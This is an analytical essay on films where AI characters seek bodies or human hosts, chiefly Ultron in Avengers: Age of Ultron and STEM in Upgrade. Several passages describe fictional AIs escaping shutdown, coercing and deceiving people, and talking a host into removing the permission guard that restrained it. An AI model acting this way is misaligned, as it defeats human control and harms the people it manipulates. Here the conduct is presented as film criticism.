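# Fictional AIs That Seek Bodies and Human Hosts

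## What does a machine mind without a body lack?

Science fiction has many stories about an artificial intelligence (AI) with a powerful mind but no body. In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), Samantha is an operating system who talks to her owner, Theodore, through an earpiece. She reads his email, organizes his files and falls in love with him, but she cannot touch him. So she finds a young woman, Isabella, who agrees to stand in for her. Isabella wears an earpiece and a tiny camera on her face, and she moves while Samantha speaks, but the evening goes badly. *Gendered AI* (2019), Sci-fi Interfaces' survey of AI characters in film and television, classifies Samantha as disembodied, apart from the proxy she procures for "one awkward scene".

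Other machines in fiction want more than an evening. The stories run from *The Invisible Boy* (1957), whose villain is a supercomputer, to *Transcendence* (2014), *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) and *Upgrade* (2018), and the machines' goals differ a good deal. The stories are worth comparing with real AI because a chatbot also starts without a body. It runs in a data centre and can act on the physical world only through a machine or a person. How much that limits it is an open question, and screenwriters have been proposing answers for almost seventy years.

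### What a program can do by itself

A disembodied AI runs on computers and acts only through the devices on its network and the people it can reach. It can read anything in digital form, calculate, write software, hold a conversation, run any connected device, and send money if it has access to an account.

An actuator is a device that turns a signal into physical movement, such as a motor, a valve, the bolt in an electronic lock, or a robot arm. Most actuators do one thing, so an AI that controls a building's locks can shut people in or out but cannot pick up a dropped pen. A machine with enough actuators hardly seems to lack a body. HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), runs a whole spaceship. Sci-fi Interfaces classes him as an "architectural" AI, one fixed to the walls of a building, and reserves "disembodied" for characters like Samantha. By the definition above,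 HAL is disembodied too, though he is connected to many actuators.

A disembodied AI needs a suitable actuator or a person to do physical work. On its own, it cannot carry a box upstairs, solder a wire or draw blood. It also cannot replace a failed disk in the computer it runs on, so it depends on people to maintain its hardware.

However fast an AI thinks, physical work, materials, experiments and waiting still limit what it can achieve. This limit is called the physical-world bottleneck. Similarly, a baker who thinks a thousand times faster than her neighbour still needs flour, kneads at the speed of her arms, and waits for the dough to rise. To find out whether a new recipe works, she has to bake it.

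Suppose a new device takes ten days to design and thirty days to build and test. An AI that designs a thousand times faster finishes the design in less than fifteen minutes, which cuts the project from forty days to about thirty. Designing a million times faster would save less than fifteen minutes more. In general, if the thinking takes time *t* and the physical part takes time *p*, an AI that thinks *s* times faster finishes in *t*/*s* + *p*, which never falls below *p*.

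But a better designer may be able to reduce *p* by building fewer prototypes, using off-the-shelf parts, or running fifty experiments at once. Much of the argument over whether a bodiless AI can be dangerous is about how far cleverness can reduce *p*.

Films mostly skip the problem of controlling a body, since a screenwriter can give a robot a working hand without having to build one. *Fiction meets fact* compares film robots with real ones such as Boston Dynamics' Atlas, a humanoid machine that can run an obstacle course. Such a robot needs an enormous amount of real-time computing to move. Endres and Frieß observe that science fiction ignores the mechanics and dwells on what the robot thinks.

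### Four ways round the limit

Fictional machines get round the bottleneck in four main ways, and each leaves them with a different problem.

The machine can make a body, as in *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. A synthetic body is a manufactured body, of metal or living tissue, that a machine mind occupies. But the machine has no hands to build its first body with, so something else has to do the physical work.

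A machine mind without a body can take over a person, as in *Upgrade*. The person becomes a host, still alive but with a machine directly controlling their body, usually through an implant. The host's body already has working hands and a face that lets the machine pass as human. But someone has to put the implant in, and the host still has a mind and may resist.

A machine can produce a child, as in *Demon Seed* (1977). If the child grows at the usual rate, this is the slowest method by many years. The child may also have a will of its own, so the machine could end up with an heir rather than a body it controls.

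A machine can also get people to do the work, as in *Eagle Eye* (2008), whose characters follow the orders of an AI that speaks to them. A human intermediary is a person who carries out a machine's physical tasks by choice, for pay, under threat or because the machine has deceived them, such as Isabella in *Her*. Unlike a host, an intermediary keeps control of their own body and can, at least in principle, refuse to continue. Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, analysed the synopses of 113 AI films by computer and found *Eagle Eye* in a group with the *Matrix* films, where telephones are essential for getting into and out of the system. The grouping makes sense because this is the only one of the four methods that a machine can begin with just a phone line. But people get tired, ask questions and sometimes call the police.

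Plenty of stories combine these. A machine that wants a synthetic body may well need human intermediaries to build it.

### Needing a body and wanting one

Two machines can take the same route to a body for different reasons. One may want a body in order to get something done (body as means), while the other wants to be embodied for its own sake (body as end). One way to tell them apart is to imagine offering each machine a reliable crew that would do any physical job it asked for, indefinitely. A machine that needs a chip soldered would accept the crew and no longer want a body, but a machine that wants to feel the sun would decline.

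The distinction also affects what sort of body makes sense. For a machine with a job to do, the human form is one option among many, and often a poor one, since a crane can lift more and a drone can travel faster. But Endres and Frieß point out that, within the logic of the films, a humanoid design lets an artificial being find its way around human society, which is full of stairs, door handles and people who prefer to talk to a face. A machine that wants a body as an end may care about the human form for its own sake, so a more capable body of another kind might not satisfy it.

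Robert Fisher, a computer scientist who keeps the University of Edinburgh's catalogue of AI films, *Representations of Artificial Intelligence in Cinema*, thinks most film AIs have fixed personalities and never come to want anything new. He lists a handful of exceptions, among them *Demon Seed*, *Electric Dreams* and *Star Trek: Generations*, in which the theme is "the urge to become human or truly alive". His entry for *Demon Seed* attributes the machine's behaviour to "its alienation about not being physical", which makes it a very clear case of an AI wanting a body as an end in itself. The other examples are less clear. Data, the android in *Star Trek: Generations*, already has a body and wants instead to be more human.

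Samantha is hard to classify. She seems to use a person as a tool when she sends for a stand-in, but she wants to be in the room, and it is unclear how a crew could do that for her.

### How many film AIs start without a body?

Most AIs in films have bodies. Fisher's table of films at the University of Edinburgh lists the body of each AI, and a rough hand count gives about 435 entries. In some 64 of them, or 15 percent, the AI is only a computer or a piece of software. Another 12 or so are virtual characters, who have a body only on a screen or inside a simulated world, and about 31 combine a computer with a robot. Nearly all the rest are robots of some kind. About one film in seven has a bodiless AI if only the first group counts, and about one in four if all three groups do.

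A volunteer-edited list of notable AI films from 1927 to 2026 shows a higher share of pure programs than Fisher does. The list has one column for programs and another for robots. Of the roughly 205 films with a mark in at least one column, about 65 have only a program, 83 have only a robot and 57 have both, so the share of pure programs is near a third. The difference is probably because Fisher includes background characters, such as the robot cookies in *Despicable Me*, while the volunteers aim to list films in which the AI matters to the plot. Background machines are nearly always robots, since a program that nobody talks to does not show up on screen.

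Very few fictional AIs count as disembodied under the strictest definition. Sci-fi Interfaces sorts 327 AI characters into nine kinds of body, with separate categories for talking cars and for computers built into walls. Only nine of the characters it counts as disembodied have a recognisably male or female voice. Eight are female, including Samantha, and the ninth is JARVIS, the butler-like program in the Iron Man films.

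These figures don't quite answer the question because none of the lists records what form an AI starts in. Sci-fi Interfaces classifies each character by its form at the end of the story, so the characters that matter here, which begin as programs and end up in bodies, are listed as robots. Fisher's table also leaves Ultron out of its row for *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, which covers the helpful computer in Iron Man's suit instead, and dates *Transcendence* a year early.

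The lists also leave out many works on purpose. Fisher omits television and most animation, and he lists cyborgs and androids separately because he considers their minds basically human. His earlier essay, *AI and Cinema* (2002), started with 256 films and kept 83 as "true" AI, after removing 36 with cyborgs, 20 with androids and 117 that he had not yet classified. This rule is reasonable for a study of artificial minds, but it could easily exclude a story about a machine that takes over a living person, since that person looks a lot like a cyborg, although *Upgrade* did make it into the later table. There is also no agreed total number of AI films from which to calculate a share. *Threat, liberation and relationship* (Kurpicz-Briki, 2024) reports that a search for "artificial intelligence" on the film database IMDb returned 735 titles in 2020, while Peiro and colleagues searched the same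 database and ended up with 113.

Even a perfect count of screen AIs would mostly reflect how people make films. Sci-fi Interfaces gives three likely reasons why so many of them pass for human: an actor plus one line of dialogue costs less than a puppet or special effects, audiences read feelings better from a face than from a glowing lens, and people like stories about people. For these reasons, a robot in a film is weak evidence that its writer thought AI would need a body.

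Bodiless machines have become more common in books, which don't depend on special-effects budgets. In *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) worked with critics and a writer to choose 115 fictional AIs, 93 of them from works that first appeared as novels. They scored each AI on traits such as language, learning and physical presence, then grouped the AIs statistically into four types. The largest was the human type, with 46 AIs, including most classic robots. The others were 26 "buddies" (mainly intelligent vehicles and equipment, including HAL), 25 "infrastructure" AIs and 18 simple machines.

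Infrastructure AIs live in networks, like Skynet in the *Terminator* films or Wintermute in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.61 for physical presence, while every other type averaged more than 0.9. None of them predates 1970, and from 1996 to 2019 they were the most common type, with 11 of 29 AIs. Across the whole sample, AIs with a strong physical presence tended to be less intelligent, and those with a network connection more intelligent. This correlation is weak evidence because experts picked the sample by hand and nearly all of it is Japanese or American, but it suggests that writers often treat a body and a great mind as alternatives. A machine that seeks a body is trying to have both. Murphy's *AI in the Movies* (2024) also has a place for such characters, among the film AIs that move between digital and material form.

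### Human motives and impersonal goals

Film AIs tend to have human motives, such as loneliness, jealousy, pride or revenge, which many scholars find misleading. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews with 25 academics who work on AI and its future, in which the human-like robot came up as one of the dominant stories. The Royal Society's *The stories we all tell about technology* (2017) contrasts such stories with real AI, much of which is part of larger systems and does things like help doctors detect breast cancer. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, objects to the motives more than the bodies. In MIT Media Lab's *How new science fiction could help us improve AI*, she says that people asked to picture a powerful AI imagine a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", whereas real systems have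 "no human intent to them whatsoever".

That last remark is right about malice, but a system can pursue a goal very effectively without feeling anything, and this possibility worries many AI researchers. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill because the project needs the valley, not because they hate ants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has warned of a "good story bias", a pull towards scenarios that make a good plot, and an indifferent machine makes a less compelling villain than a vengeful one.

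An AI with an impersonal goal, such as curing a disease or manufacturing paper clips, has good reason to want a body, or the use of someone else's, as a means. Either goal requires a building full of equipment and something to operate it. It is less obvious why a system built to prevent wars or manage a power grid would value having a body for its own sake. A machine that learned from human writing might pick up that wish, since people are generally attached to having bodies. In most films, though, the machine has the wish because the writer gave it one.

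## Why does Ultron want a synthetic body when he already has robots?

Ultron is the villain of *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), a superhero film that Joss Whedon wrote and directed. Tony Stark (Iron Man) and the scientist Bruce Banner (the Hulk) create him as a program to defend the whole planet, which they complete using an artificial mind found in the gem of a captured sceptre. He decides almost at once that saving the Earth means getting rid of humanity. By the middle of the film he commands an army of robots, yet he goes to great trouble to get a better body, made partly of living tissue, which he then loses.

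### How Ultron builds his bodies

Ultron wakes up without a body in Stark's tower, where Stark keeps a squad of networked robots called the Iron Legion. This lets Ultron build a crude body from damaged parts and walk into the Avengers' party in it. The heroes smash this body, but Ultron escapes over the internet while one of the robots flies off with the sceptre.

Ultron next finds the factory he needs in Sokovia, a fictional Eastern European country, at a base that belonged to Baron von Strucker until the Avengers arrested him. He upgrades his own body there and builds drones, so from then on he can make many ordinary metal bodies. He also recruits Wanda and Pietro Maximoff, twins with superpowers who hate Stark because his company's weapons killed their parents.

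The better body requires vibranium, a fictional metal that is very rare and extremely hard to damage. Ultron buys it from Ulysses Klaue, an arms dealer in Johannesburg, by moving billions into his accounts in a few seconds. A program with access to a bank could have made the payment without a body, though it would still have needed someone to collect the metal.

Vibranium alone would only give Ultron a tougher robot. He also needs living tissue, which means he needs Dr. Helen Cho and the Regeneration Cradle, the tissue-printing machine she developed, which is in Seoul. Marvel Cinematic Universe Wiki's *Avengers*, a fan-written account of the film, credits Banner with working out that Ultron will want the Cradle. Ultron reaches Seoul first and uses the sceptre to control Cho's mind. She combines the vibranium with synthetic tissue, and the sceptre's gem goes into the new body as well.

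Ultron then has to wait while his mind copies into the new brain. When he asks how long it will take, Cho tells him, "There are no shortcuts."

The delay ruins Ultron's plan. Wanda, who can read minds, can now read Ultron's because part of it is in a living brain, and she learns that he means to wipe out humanity. She frees Cho, who breaks off the upload, and Ultron shoots Cho for it. Captain America, Hawkeye and Black Widow then capture the body after a chase through the city. Shmoop's *Avengers*, part of an online study guide, credits those three with stopping the upload, but Wanda and Cho have already stopped it.

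Stark and Banner upload Stark's old assistant program, JARVIS, into the body. JARVIS has been hiding on the internet since Ultron seemed to destroy him. Thor helps activate the body with lightning, and the new being, the Vision, joins the Avengers.

Almost everything Ultron uses first belonged to someone else. Stark built the first robots, Strucker equipped the base, Klaue obtained the metal and Cho developed the Cradle. Taking over finished equipment greatly reduces *p*, the time that physical work takes in the earlier formula, so Ultron can do in days what would take a company years. The upload is the only step he can't speed up, and he fails during it.

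Ultron also depends on people throughout. Klaue works for pay and the twins work for a cause whose real aim they don't know, so all three are human intermediaries. Cho is harder to classify. Ultron controls her mind, so she isn't an intermediary, but he doesn't move her arms and legs, so she isn't a host in the usual sense. He needs her knowledge of the Cradle, because if he controlled only her muscles, he would have to know how to do her job himself.

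### What can the new body do that a robot can't?

Ultron's drones already build, carry and fight for him, and he speaks and acts through them. They are close to the reliable crew in the earlier test of means and ends. BFI's *Avengers* (2015), a review in the British Film Institute's magazine *Sight & Sound*, calls him "multiple-bodied". He wants the new body anyway, which suggests he wants it as an end in itself.

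The test isn't quite fair to Ultron, because the new body is much better than a drone. The Marvel wiki says that he is after "a more powerful body", and TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling conventions, says the finished Vision is about as strong and tough as Thor, thanks to the vibranium in his cells. Vision also has the gem, a source of enormous power. The Avengers destroy drones by the dozen, so Ultron would benefit from a body they couldn't destroy.

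A durable synthetic body would also protect Ultron if he could no longer move between machines. Early in the film, losing a body does him little harm because he can escape over the internet into another. In the final battle, the Vision shuts him out of the network, and after that he survives only in the machines he already occupies.

Ultron doesn't need the synthetic body to carry out his plan for humanity. He first looks for nuclear launch codes, but JARVIS thwarts him by repeatedly changing them. After losing the body in Seoul, he uses his remaining vibranium for a machine that lifts much of Sokovia's capital into the sky so that he can drop it like an asteroid, and he nearly succeeds. If anything, the synthetic body is a distraction, since making it uses up some of the metal and leads him to lose the twins, the gem and Cho.

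Ultron talks about evolution and beauty rather than strength. He asks how humanity can be saved if it isn't "allowed to evolve", and he describes meteors clearing the world for a new kind of man. After the Avengers take the body, he tells the captured Black Widow, "I was meant to be beautiful." Moments later a bigger metal Ultron tears apart the one that is speaking and takes over the conversation, but this stronger body doesn't make up for the one he lost.

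The best reading is that Ultron wants the body mainly for its own sake. Strength and durability explain the choice of vibranium, but not the living tissue, or why he is still upset when he has a perfectly good robot to use.

### What Whedon said about Ultron's motives

Whedon's interviews support this reading up to a point. In *Joss Whedon Talks Avengers*, he told *Empire* magazine's Phil de Semlyen that Ultron is "genuinely disturbed" and "not a creature of logic". In the longer quotation in SlashFilm's *Joss Whedon Explains Ultron As A "Genuinely Disturbed" Robot*, he says he is finding in Ultron "everything a robot never is". He also told James Spader, who plays Ultron, that the character is "incredibly immature" and "like a powerful teenager", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Avengers*, a guide to the film's new characters. A character like this seems unlikely to choose his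 body by comparing costs and benefits.

In Screen Rant's *How & Why Ultron's Origins & Powers Are Different*, Whedon also describes Ultron as a robot who hates the Avengers and would have "every issue that a robot's going to have with humanity anyway". In Uproxx's *Joss Whedon on creating his beautiful monster for Avengers*, Whedon told reporters on the set that Ultron feels "a certain distance from humanity" and that he wanted the audience to understand Ultron's pain. Ultron might want a body of flesh to close this distance, or to replace humanity with something better, but none of these interviews directly explains why he wants living tissue.

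One possible clue is Whedon's description of the Vision in JoBlo's *Joss Whedon talks The Vision and Ultron from Avengers*. He says the Vision is artificial life, free of the "pain and self-doubt" that trouble the others, and very certain when he arrives. If so, the body Ultron designed for himself ends up with a much calmer mind than Ultron's.

Whedon also decided that Ultron would create the Vision before there was a motive for it, so the motive had to fit the plot. He recalls in the Uproxx interview that, before agreeing to make the first Avengers film, he told Marvel that the second must have Ultron as its villain and that "he has to create the Vision". Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Avengers* complains that even the end of the world seems to be mainly a plot device in this film. The same could be said of the body, so it would be a mistake to read too much theory into it.

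### The Vision in the comics

Ultron and the Vision both first appeared in 1968 in Marvel's comic *The Avengers*, by writer Roy Thomas and artist John Buscema. Ultron appears in issue 54 disguised as a villain called the Crimson Cowl, and in issue 55 under his own name, Ultron-5. In the comics, he keeps improving his own body over hundreds of numbered versions, but the Vision is a separate project.

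The Vision first appears in issue 57, as an android Ultron has built with a mind copied from a superhero's brain. Ultron sends him to destroy the Avengers, but the Vision changes sides. Ultron never plans to inhabit this Vision, who is a soldier and arguably a son. His story is therefore closer to fiction about machines that want children than to fiction about machines that want bodies for themselves.

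The film also replaces Ultron's creator from the comics, Hank Pym (the first Ant-Man), with Stark and Banner. As Screen Rant points out, cinema audiences didn't meet Pym until *Ant-Man*, which came out after *Age of Ultron*.

Early publicity for the film was closer to the comic. MovieWeb (2014), summarising a report in *Entertainment Weekly*, wrote that Ultron would design the Vision to show that he has the power to create life. He could do that without ever occupying the body. In the finished film he tries to upload himself into it, so the report describes his motive badly, although some pride in creation may remain in how he talks about the body.

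### Why the best body is the easiest to stop

Ultron's drones are hard to defeat because they all share his mind, so any one of them can do the work of another. In Sokovia, Wanda tears apart his main body to avenge her brother, but a drone immediately switches on the machine that drops the city.

Unlike the robots, the synthetic body requires vibranium, a rare metal, as well as a one-of-a-kind gem, a Cradle, someone who knows how to run it, and enough time for an uninterrupted upload. Losing any of these would stop the project. The Avengers fail to keep the metal from Ultron in Johannesburg, but they get another chance to stop him in Seoul. Once Cho is free and the body is gone, Ultron still has vibranium and drones but can't start again.

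Ultron's dependence on Cho seems the most realistic part of the story. He uses a magic sceptre to get her help, and she sabotages him as soon as its effect ends. Without the sceptre, he would have to hire, trick or threaten her, then trust her with the most delicate work. An unwilling expert can do the work badly in many ways, and a machine that needs her expertise may not be able to tell.

Another risk, which Ultron doesn't seem to consider, is that a body that can accept his uploaded mind can also accept someone else's. His enemies take the body and upload JARVIS into it, creating the Vision, who eventually destroys Ultron's last remaining drone.

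### Grown, printed and bargained for

In *Virtuosity* (1995), a sympathetic engineer helps an AI get a body. SID 6.7 is a virtual criminal used to train police officers, and his personality combines those of many serial killers. When his programmer, Darrel Lindenmeyer, tells him that he faces a shutdown, SID suggests escaping with the help of a colleague, Clyde Reilly, who can grow android bodies. Lindenmeyer offers Reilly a compliant virtual woman to bring to life, then swaps her module for SID's. As soon as SID has a body, he kills Reilly. The plan needs only these two people and equipment they already have. SID first wants a body so he can escape, but he soon enjoys using it to perform, killing people in front of crowds and taking over a television studio. The body can repair itself, but SID's personality is stored on a removable module. After the hero destroys the body, the police put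 the module back into virtual reality and trick SID into revealing where he has hidden a child.

In *Tron: Ares* (2025), bodies are easy to make but don't last. A particle laser can turn programs from a digital world called the Grid into solid people and vehicles, which fall apart after 29 minutes. The time limit doesn't much trouble Julian Dillinger, who runs one of two rival technology companies. He presents the program Ares to investors as an expendable soldier, and he can print him again. Dillinger orders Ares to seize a "permanence code" that makes printed things last, but Ares turns against him and offers to free a captured rival, Eve Kim, if she will help him become permanent. Ares comes to want a body for its own sake, rather than for Dillinger's purposes, and spends the end of the film travelling the world. Printing a body takes little work but still depends on equipment, so Dillinger's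 other programs can't come back after Eve's colleagues shut down his mainframe.

In *M3GAN 2.0* (2025), M3GAN, the murderous robot doll of *M3GAN* (2022), has lost her first body but survives as a backup in the smart home of her maker, Gemma. She offers to help stop AMELIA, a military android based on her own design, in return for a new body. Gemma doesn't trust her and puts her in Moxie, a small, harmless toy robot, until M3GAN proves herself. Gemma and her team later build her a proper body. This arrangement is more sensible than Ultron's, since the experts work willingly and can give the machine a weak body before a strong one. M3GAN's motive is largely practical, and she later gives up the new body to destroy AMELIA with an electromagnetic pulse, having kept a second backup.

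*M3GAN 2.0* also puts M3GAN briefly inside a person. Christian, a campaigner against AI who turns out to have been controlling AMELIA, has a neural implant put into Gemma to make her obey him. M3GAN uploads herself to the implant before he shuts down M3GAN's body, and she helps Gemma escape. Gemma is therefore host to a machine mind, but the machine is on her side, and the person who wanted to enslave her is human. AMELIA, by then acting for herself, later kills Christian and takes his hand because she needs it to open a vault that recognises its shape.

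### Ultron gets the body in *VisionQuest*

In Marvel's *VisionQuest*, an eight-part series that Disney+ released between October 13 and November 10, 2026, Ultron no longer has a robot body. The Vision has put him in the Mindspace, a simulated house inside the Vision's mind, where Ultron paints, uses the internet and looks like a human being. SuperHeroHype's *VisionQuest Creator on How Much of 'Human' Ultron Will Appear* quotes the showrunner, Terry Matalas, as saying that the robot appears but that viewers see "a lot of James Spader and a lot of Paul Bettany together". Bettany plays the Vision.

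In the fourth episode, Ultron finally gets to use the body he designed. The Vision is losing a fight with Jocasta, an android based on a dead scientist, and hands control to Ultron, who shuts the Vision inside the Mindspace and walks away in his body. An episode later, Ultron gives up the body by persuading the Vision to lower a firewall, which lets the Vision take it back and lets Ultron escape into the digital world. Ultron told Black Widow in 2015 that he was meant to be beautiful, so he may have changed since then, or he may never have wanted to share the body.

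Ultron gets a different body in the finale. Jocasta has designed a swarm of microscopic robots to control human minds, and after her apparent death the swarm merges with Ultron and gives him a physical form. Even this body depends on people, because the robots were in a vault that opens only with biological markers from the scientists who founded her company. Jocasta has been killing her former colleagues to collect those markers. Ultron tries once more to wipe out humanity, but the Vision talks him out of it. He then destroys most of the swarm and keeps a little.

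This time, a human wants the Vision's body most. Virgil Horton, who helped rebuild the Vision and created Jocasta from his late wife's mind, plans to transfer himself into it so that he and Jocasta can be together forever. In *VisionQuest's Finale Finally Pays Off A Story Marvel Started In Avengers*, Mathai (2026) finds this plot less compelling than Ultron's rage at losing Jocasta, whom he has come to love. By then Ultron's grief has little to do with having a body, because he fell in love with her in a simulation before he had one.

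## How does STEM take control of its host in Upgrade?

STEM, the computer chip in Leigh Whannell's film *Upgrade* (2018), takes over the body of a living man, whereas Ultron had to have his new body made. The man is Grey Trace, a car mechanic in 2046 who dislikes computers, and for much of the film STEM politely asks his permission before using his body. The film seems to be a revenge story until the last few minutes, which reveal that STEM arranged nearly everything that has happened to Grey, including the murder he is avenging.

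### The plan in the order STEM carries it out

STEM begins in the underground home of its inventor, Eron Keen, a reclusive technology billionaire. The chip can control a person's muscles, but only after someone implants it. Near the end of the film, Keen confesses that STEM has long dominated every part of his life and has forced him to serve its goal of becoming human.

The film never makes clear how STEM managed this. The review blog *It Came From The Cineplex* (2018) calls it a huge plot hole, because Keen could have dropped the chip on the floor and stepped on it. That's a fair complaint, but a program that can communicate with a lonely man might find something to blackmail him with, just as people blackmail each other by letter.

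STEM then needs a body. In *Upgrading Our Views*, a chapter of an open textbook on AI in the media, Bonney says STEM chooses Grey because he has no computer implants. Grey restores old cars, and he and his wife, Asha, deliver one to Keen, who shows them the chip. On the way home, their self-driving car goes out of control and crashes, and four men soon arrive. They kill Asha and shoot Grey in the neck, severing his spinal cord. Fisk, their leader, later admits that someone hired them to paralyse Grey so that he would need the implant, and his phone has messages from Keen. STEM therefore relies on Keen, whom it has coerced, to give the orders and on paid men to carry them out. STEM may have crashed the car itself, since it later makes an automated car hit a detective who is following Grey.

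STEM has to wait some months while Grey recovers. After Grey attempts suicide, Keen visits him and offers the implant. *UPGRADE Insists On Taking Tech Seriously* (2018), from the film site Birth.Movies.Death., says that STEM feeds Keen the words that persuade Grey. The operation is secret and unapproved, so Grey signs a non-disclosure agreement and has to pretend in public that he still can't walk. The secrecy helps STEM because no independent doctor will examine the chip.

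At first the chip seems to do only what Keen promised. As Bonney explains, Grey's brain gives a command and STEM carries it out. Then, while Grey watches drone footage of the murder, STEM speaks to him by sending sound waves to his eardrums. STEM can't read his mind, so he has to reply aloud.

STEM identifies one of the killers, Serk, from the footage, and Grey breaks into his house. Serk comes home and starts beating Grey. STEM tells Grey, "I need your permission to operate independently," a line quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Upgrade review*. Grey agrees, and STEM kills Serk with his own knife before handing back control. Grey gives permission again in a bar, where STEM beats up several men and then tortures Tolan, another of the killers, who names Fisk before he dies.

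Keen has been tracking the chip and has already told Grey to stop. He tries to shut it down remotely, and Grey's legs begin to fail. STEM sends Grey to a hacker called Jamie, who removes its "input guard", the restriction that made it ask for permission. Keen's attempt may have been sincere, which would mean he could still rebel against STEM, or STEM may have told him to do it as a trick to get the guard removed.

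Grey wants to give up the hunt after this. STEM tells him that Fisk will come and kill them both, and that it can now move his body without his consent. It takes him to Fisk, whom they kill. Grey then goes to Keen's house for revenge, where Keen confesses and STEM kills him. Grey fights for control of his own arms, stabs himself in the hand and appears to shoot himself.

Grey dreams that he has woken up in a hospital bed, able to move, with Asha beside him. His body is still in Keen's house, where STEM tells the detective, Cortez, that the strain has broken Grey's mind, as STEM had intended all along. STEM then kills Cortez and walks out.

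The dream is the oddest part of the plan. Removing the guard lets STEM move Grey's limbs, but Grey can still fight for control of them, so STEM has to make him stop trying. It does this with grief and horror, after months of preparation. There is little reason to expect that a broken mind would retreat into a pleasant dream and leave its body in working order for someone else. Even if a real implant could move a person's limbs, this last step would still depend on a guess about psychology.

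### Why Grey keeps saying yes

Until Jamie removes the guard, Grey is partly a host and partly a human intermediary. STEM moves his limbs during the fights, but Grey can refuse to let it. Between fights, Grey drives, breaks into houses and questions people, mostly because he wants to.

Each time Grey agrees to something, he has a good reason. If he refuses the implant, he stays paralysed. If he refuses STEM in Serk's kitchen, Serk will probably kill him. In the bar he faces several violent men, and on the way to Jamie's flat he is losing the use of his legs while Fisk is looking for him. A sensible person might say yes every time, and it would be hard to say when Grey should have refused.

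But each decision affects the next. After STEM kills Serk, Grey can't easily go to the police, so he is more likely to need STEM in the next fight. Killing Tolan makes this worse. Birth.Movies.Death. compares STEM to an abusive friend who uses the high points of a relationship to hide the manipulation. In the bar, for example, Grey enjoys hitting Tolan and boasts of being a ninja, then looks away at STEM's suggestion and opens his eyes to see that his own hands have tortured Tolan.

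Grey also becomes more comfortable with each takeover. In The AU Review's *SXSW Interview*, Logan Marshall-Green, who plays him, says Grey lags behind in the first fight but is "a little cocky" in the second and helps by looking ahead.

Grey also doesn't know that STEM created the emergencies. He gives it permission because he thinks it is a medical device that happens to be good at fighting, and he would surely refuse if he knew it had given his wife's killers their orders. He sets no conditions when he agrees to let STEM operate independently, and only learns afterwards that this includes cutting a man's head open.

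The guard seems to work. STEM asks for permission even when Serk is close to killing them both, which suggests it can't act without it. But the guard restricts only STEM's control of Grey's limbs, not what it says to him. STEM can therefore talk Grey into having the guard removed, and it needs to succeed only once, because after that his refusals have no effect.

In *Upgrade*, Grey can choose how much permission to give STEM and whether to tell anyone about it. Swampflix (2018), a film review site, calls it a film about "a self-driving body" and says the first choice is the only one. Cortez visits Grey more than once and plainly suspects that something is wrong, but he lies to her, partly to hide the killings and partly because he promised Keen to keep the implant secret.

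### Filming a body that someone else is steering

The script gave little direction for Grey's movement except that it should look strange and stilted. Whannell's agent suggested giving him a visible suit, like Iron Man's. In the interview *Leigh Whannell Gets an Upgrade* (Whittaker, 2018), Whannell explains that Marshall-Green instead practised in his backyard and sent him videos. Whannell replied with notes such as "Less Tin Man-y" and "Don't robot dance". He wanted the movement to be fluid and graceful because he thought a very good machine would waste no effort.

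A movement coach taught Marshall-Green to stand perfectly straight after Grey's operation, and the actor made Grey slouch before it so that viewers would notice the difference. Controlling his face was harder. STEM controls Grey only from the neck down at first, so Marshall-Green had to look frightened or disgusted while his arms fought with complete confidence. In Rue Morgue's *Exclusive “UPGRADE” Interview, Pt. 2*, he describes the idea as an "emotional head on this physical stick". He spent a month learning the fights and tried not to let his face show that he knew them. Bonney notices that in the first fight Grey has to duck his own head, since STEM can't move it for him.

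The crew also strapped a phone to Marshall-Green under his clothes, and the camera used the phone's motion sensor to copy his movements. When he tips backwards, the camera tips with him, so his body stays fixed in the frame while the room appears to swing around it. His body seems to move by different rules from everything else on screen.

Simon Maiden, who voices STEM, sat in a separate booth during the scenes and spoke to Marshall-Green through a working earpiece, so the two actors were really talking to each other. Whannell wrote the first fight as brutal and only realised it was funny when he watched the footage of Grey looking horrified as his own hands broke plates over Serk's head. The scene is both funny and frightening because Grey is watching his own body fight without him.

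### What Whannell says the film is about

In Birth.Movies.Death.'s *Leigh Whannell Talks UPGRADE, Cronenberg Movies & Making Perfect Audience Moments* (2018), Whannell says he started with an image of a quadriplegic controlled by a computer, then worked backwards by asking how the man came to be paralysed and "What does the computer want?" STEM's wish to be human answers the second question. Whannell came up with the motive after the situation, as Whedon did with Ultron.

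Director Leigh Whannell read about the technology later, including Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, a book on the merging of people and machines. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘Upgrade’ director Leigh Whannell brings sci-fi action thrills to our tech-obsessed times* (2018), he says that robots interested him less than people putting technology into their own bodies, and that "we invite it willingly". This fits the film, since STEM gets so far by being invited. He told The Spool's *Upgrade’s Leigh Whannell on Crafting the Futuristic World* (2018) that viewers gradually realise they should fear the chip rather than the "bad guys".

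His other explanation is more personal. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *'Saw' mastermind Leigh Whannell on his new sci-fi movie* (2018), Whannell agreed with the interviewer that characters in his films keep losing control of themselves, and said he has always feared serious illness and being incapacitated. He also insists in SlashFilm's *'Upgrade' Director And Cast On Making A Sci-Fi Action Movie* that the film is a thriller first and that audiences are free to ignore its warning. So STEM shouldn't be treated as his prediction of how an AI would behave. His view of people is better supported, since they do hand over control of things when it's convenient.

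### Can a program want a body before it has one?

In *AI Films and the Fudging of Consciousness*, a 2023 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the philosopher Stephen Asma likes *Upgrade* because it takes the body seriously. Other films, such as *Transcendence*, treat the body as something a mind can do without. But he thinks *Upgrade* makes a "fatal mistake" in giving STEM wants that it can't satisfy without a body, because a program without a body couldn't have wants at all.

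Asma argues that a felt push to act underlies everything people do, from playing chess to writing an email. The philosopher Spinoza called this push *conatus* (striving), and Asma identifies it with the brain's dopamine system. He holds that information processing has no purpose or direction without such feelings, and that they need a body, or at least some sort of central nervous system. On this view, STEM couldn't have wanted anything while it was a chip in Keen's house, so its plan would never have started.

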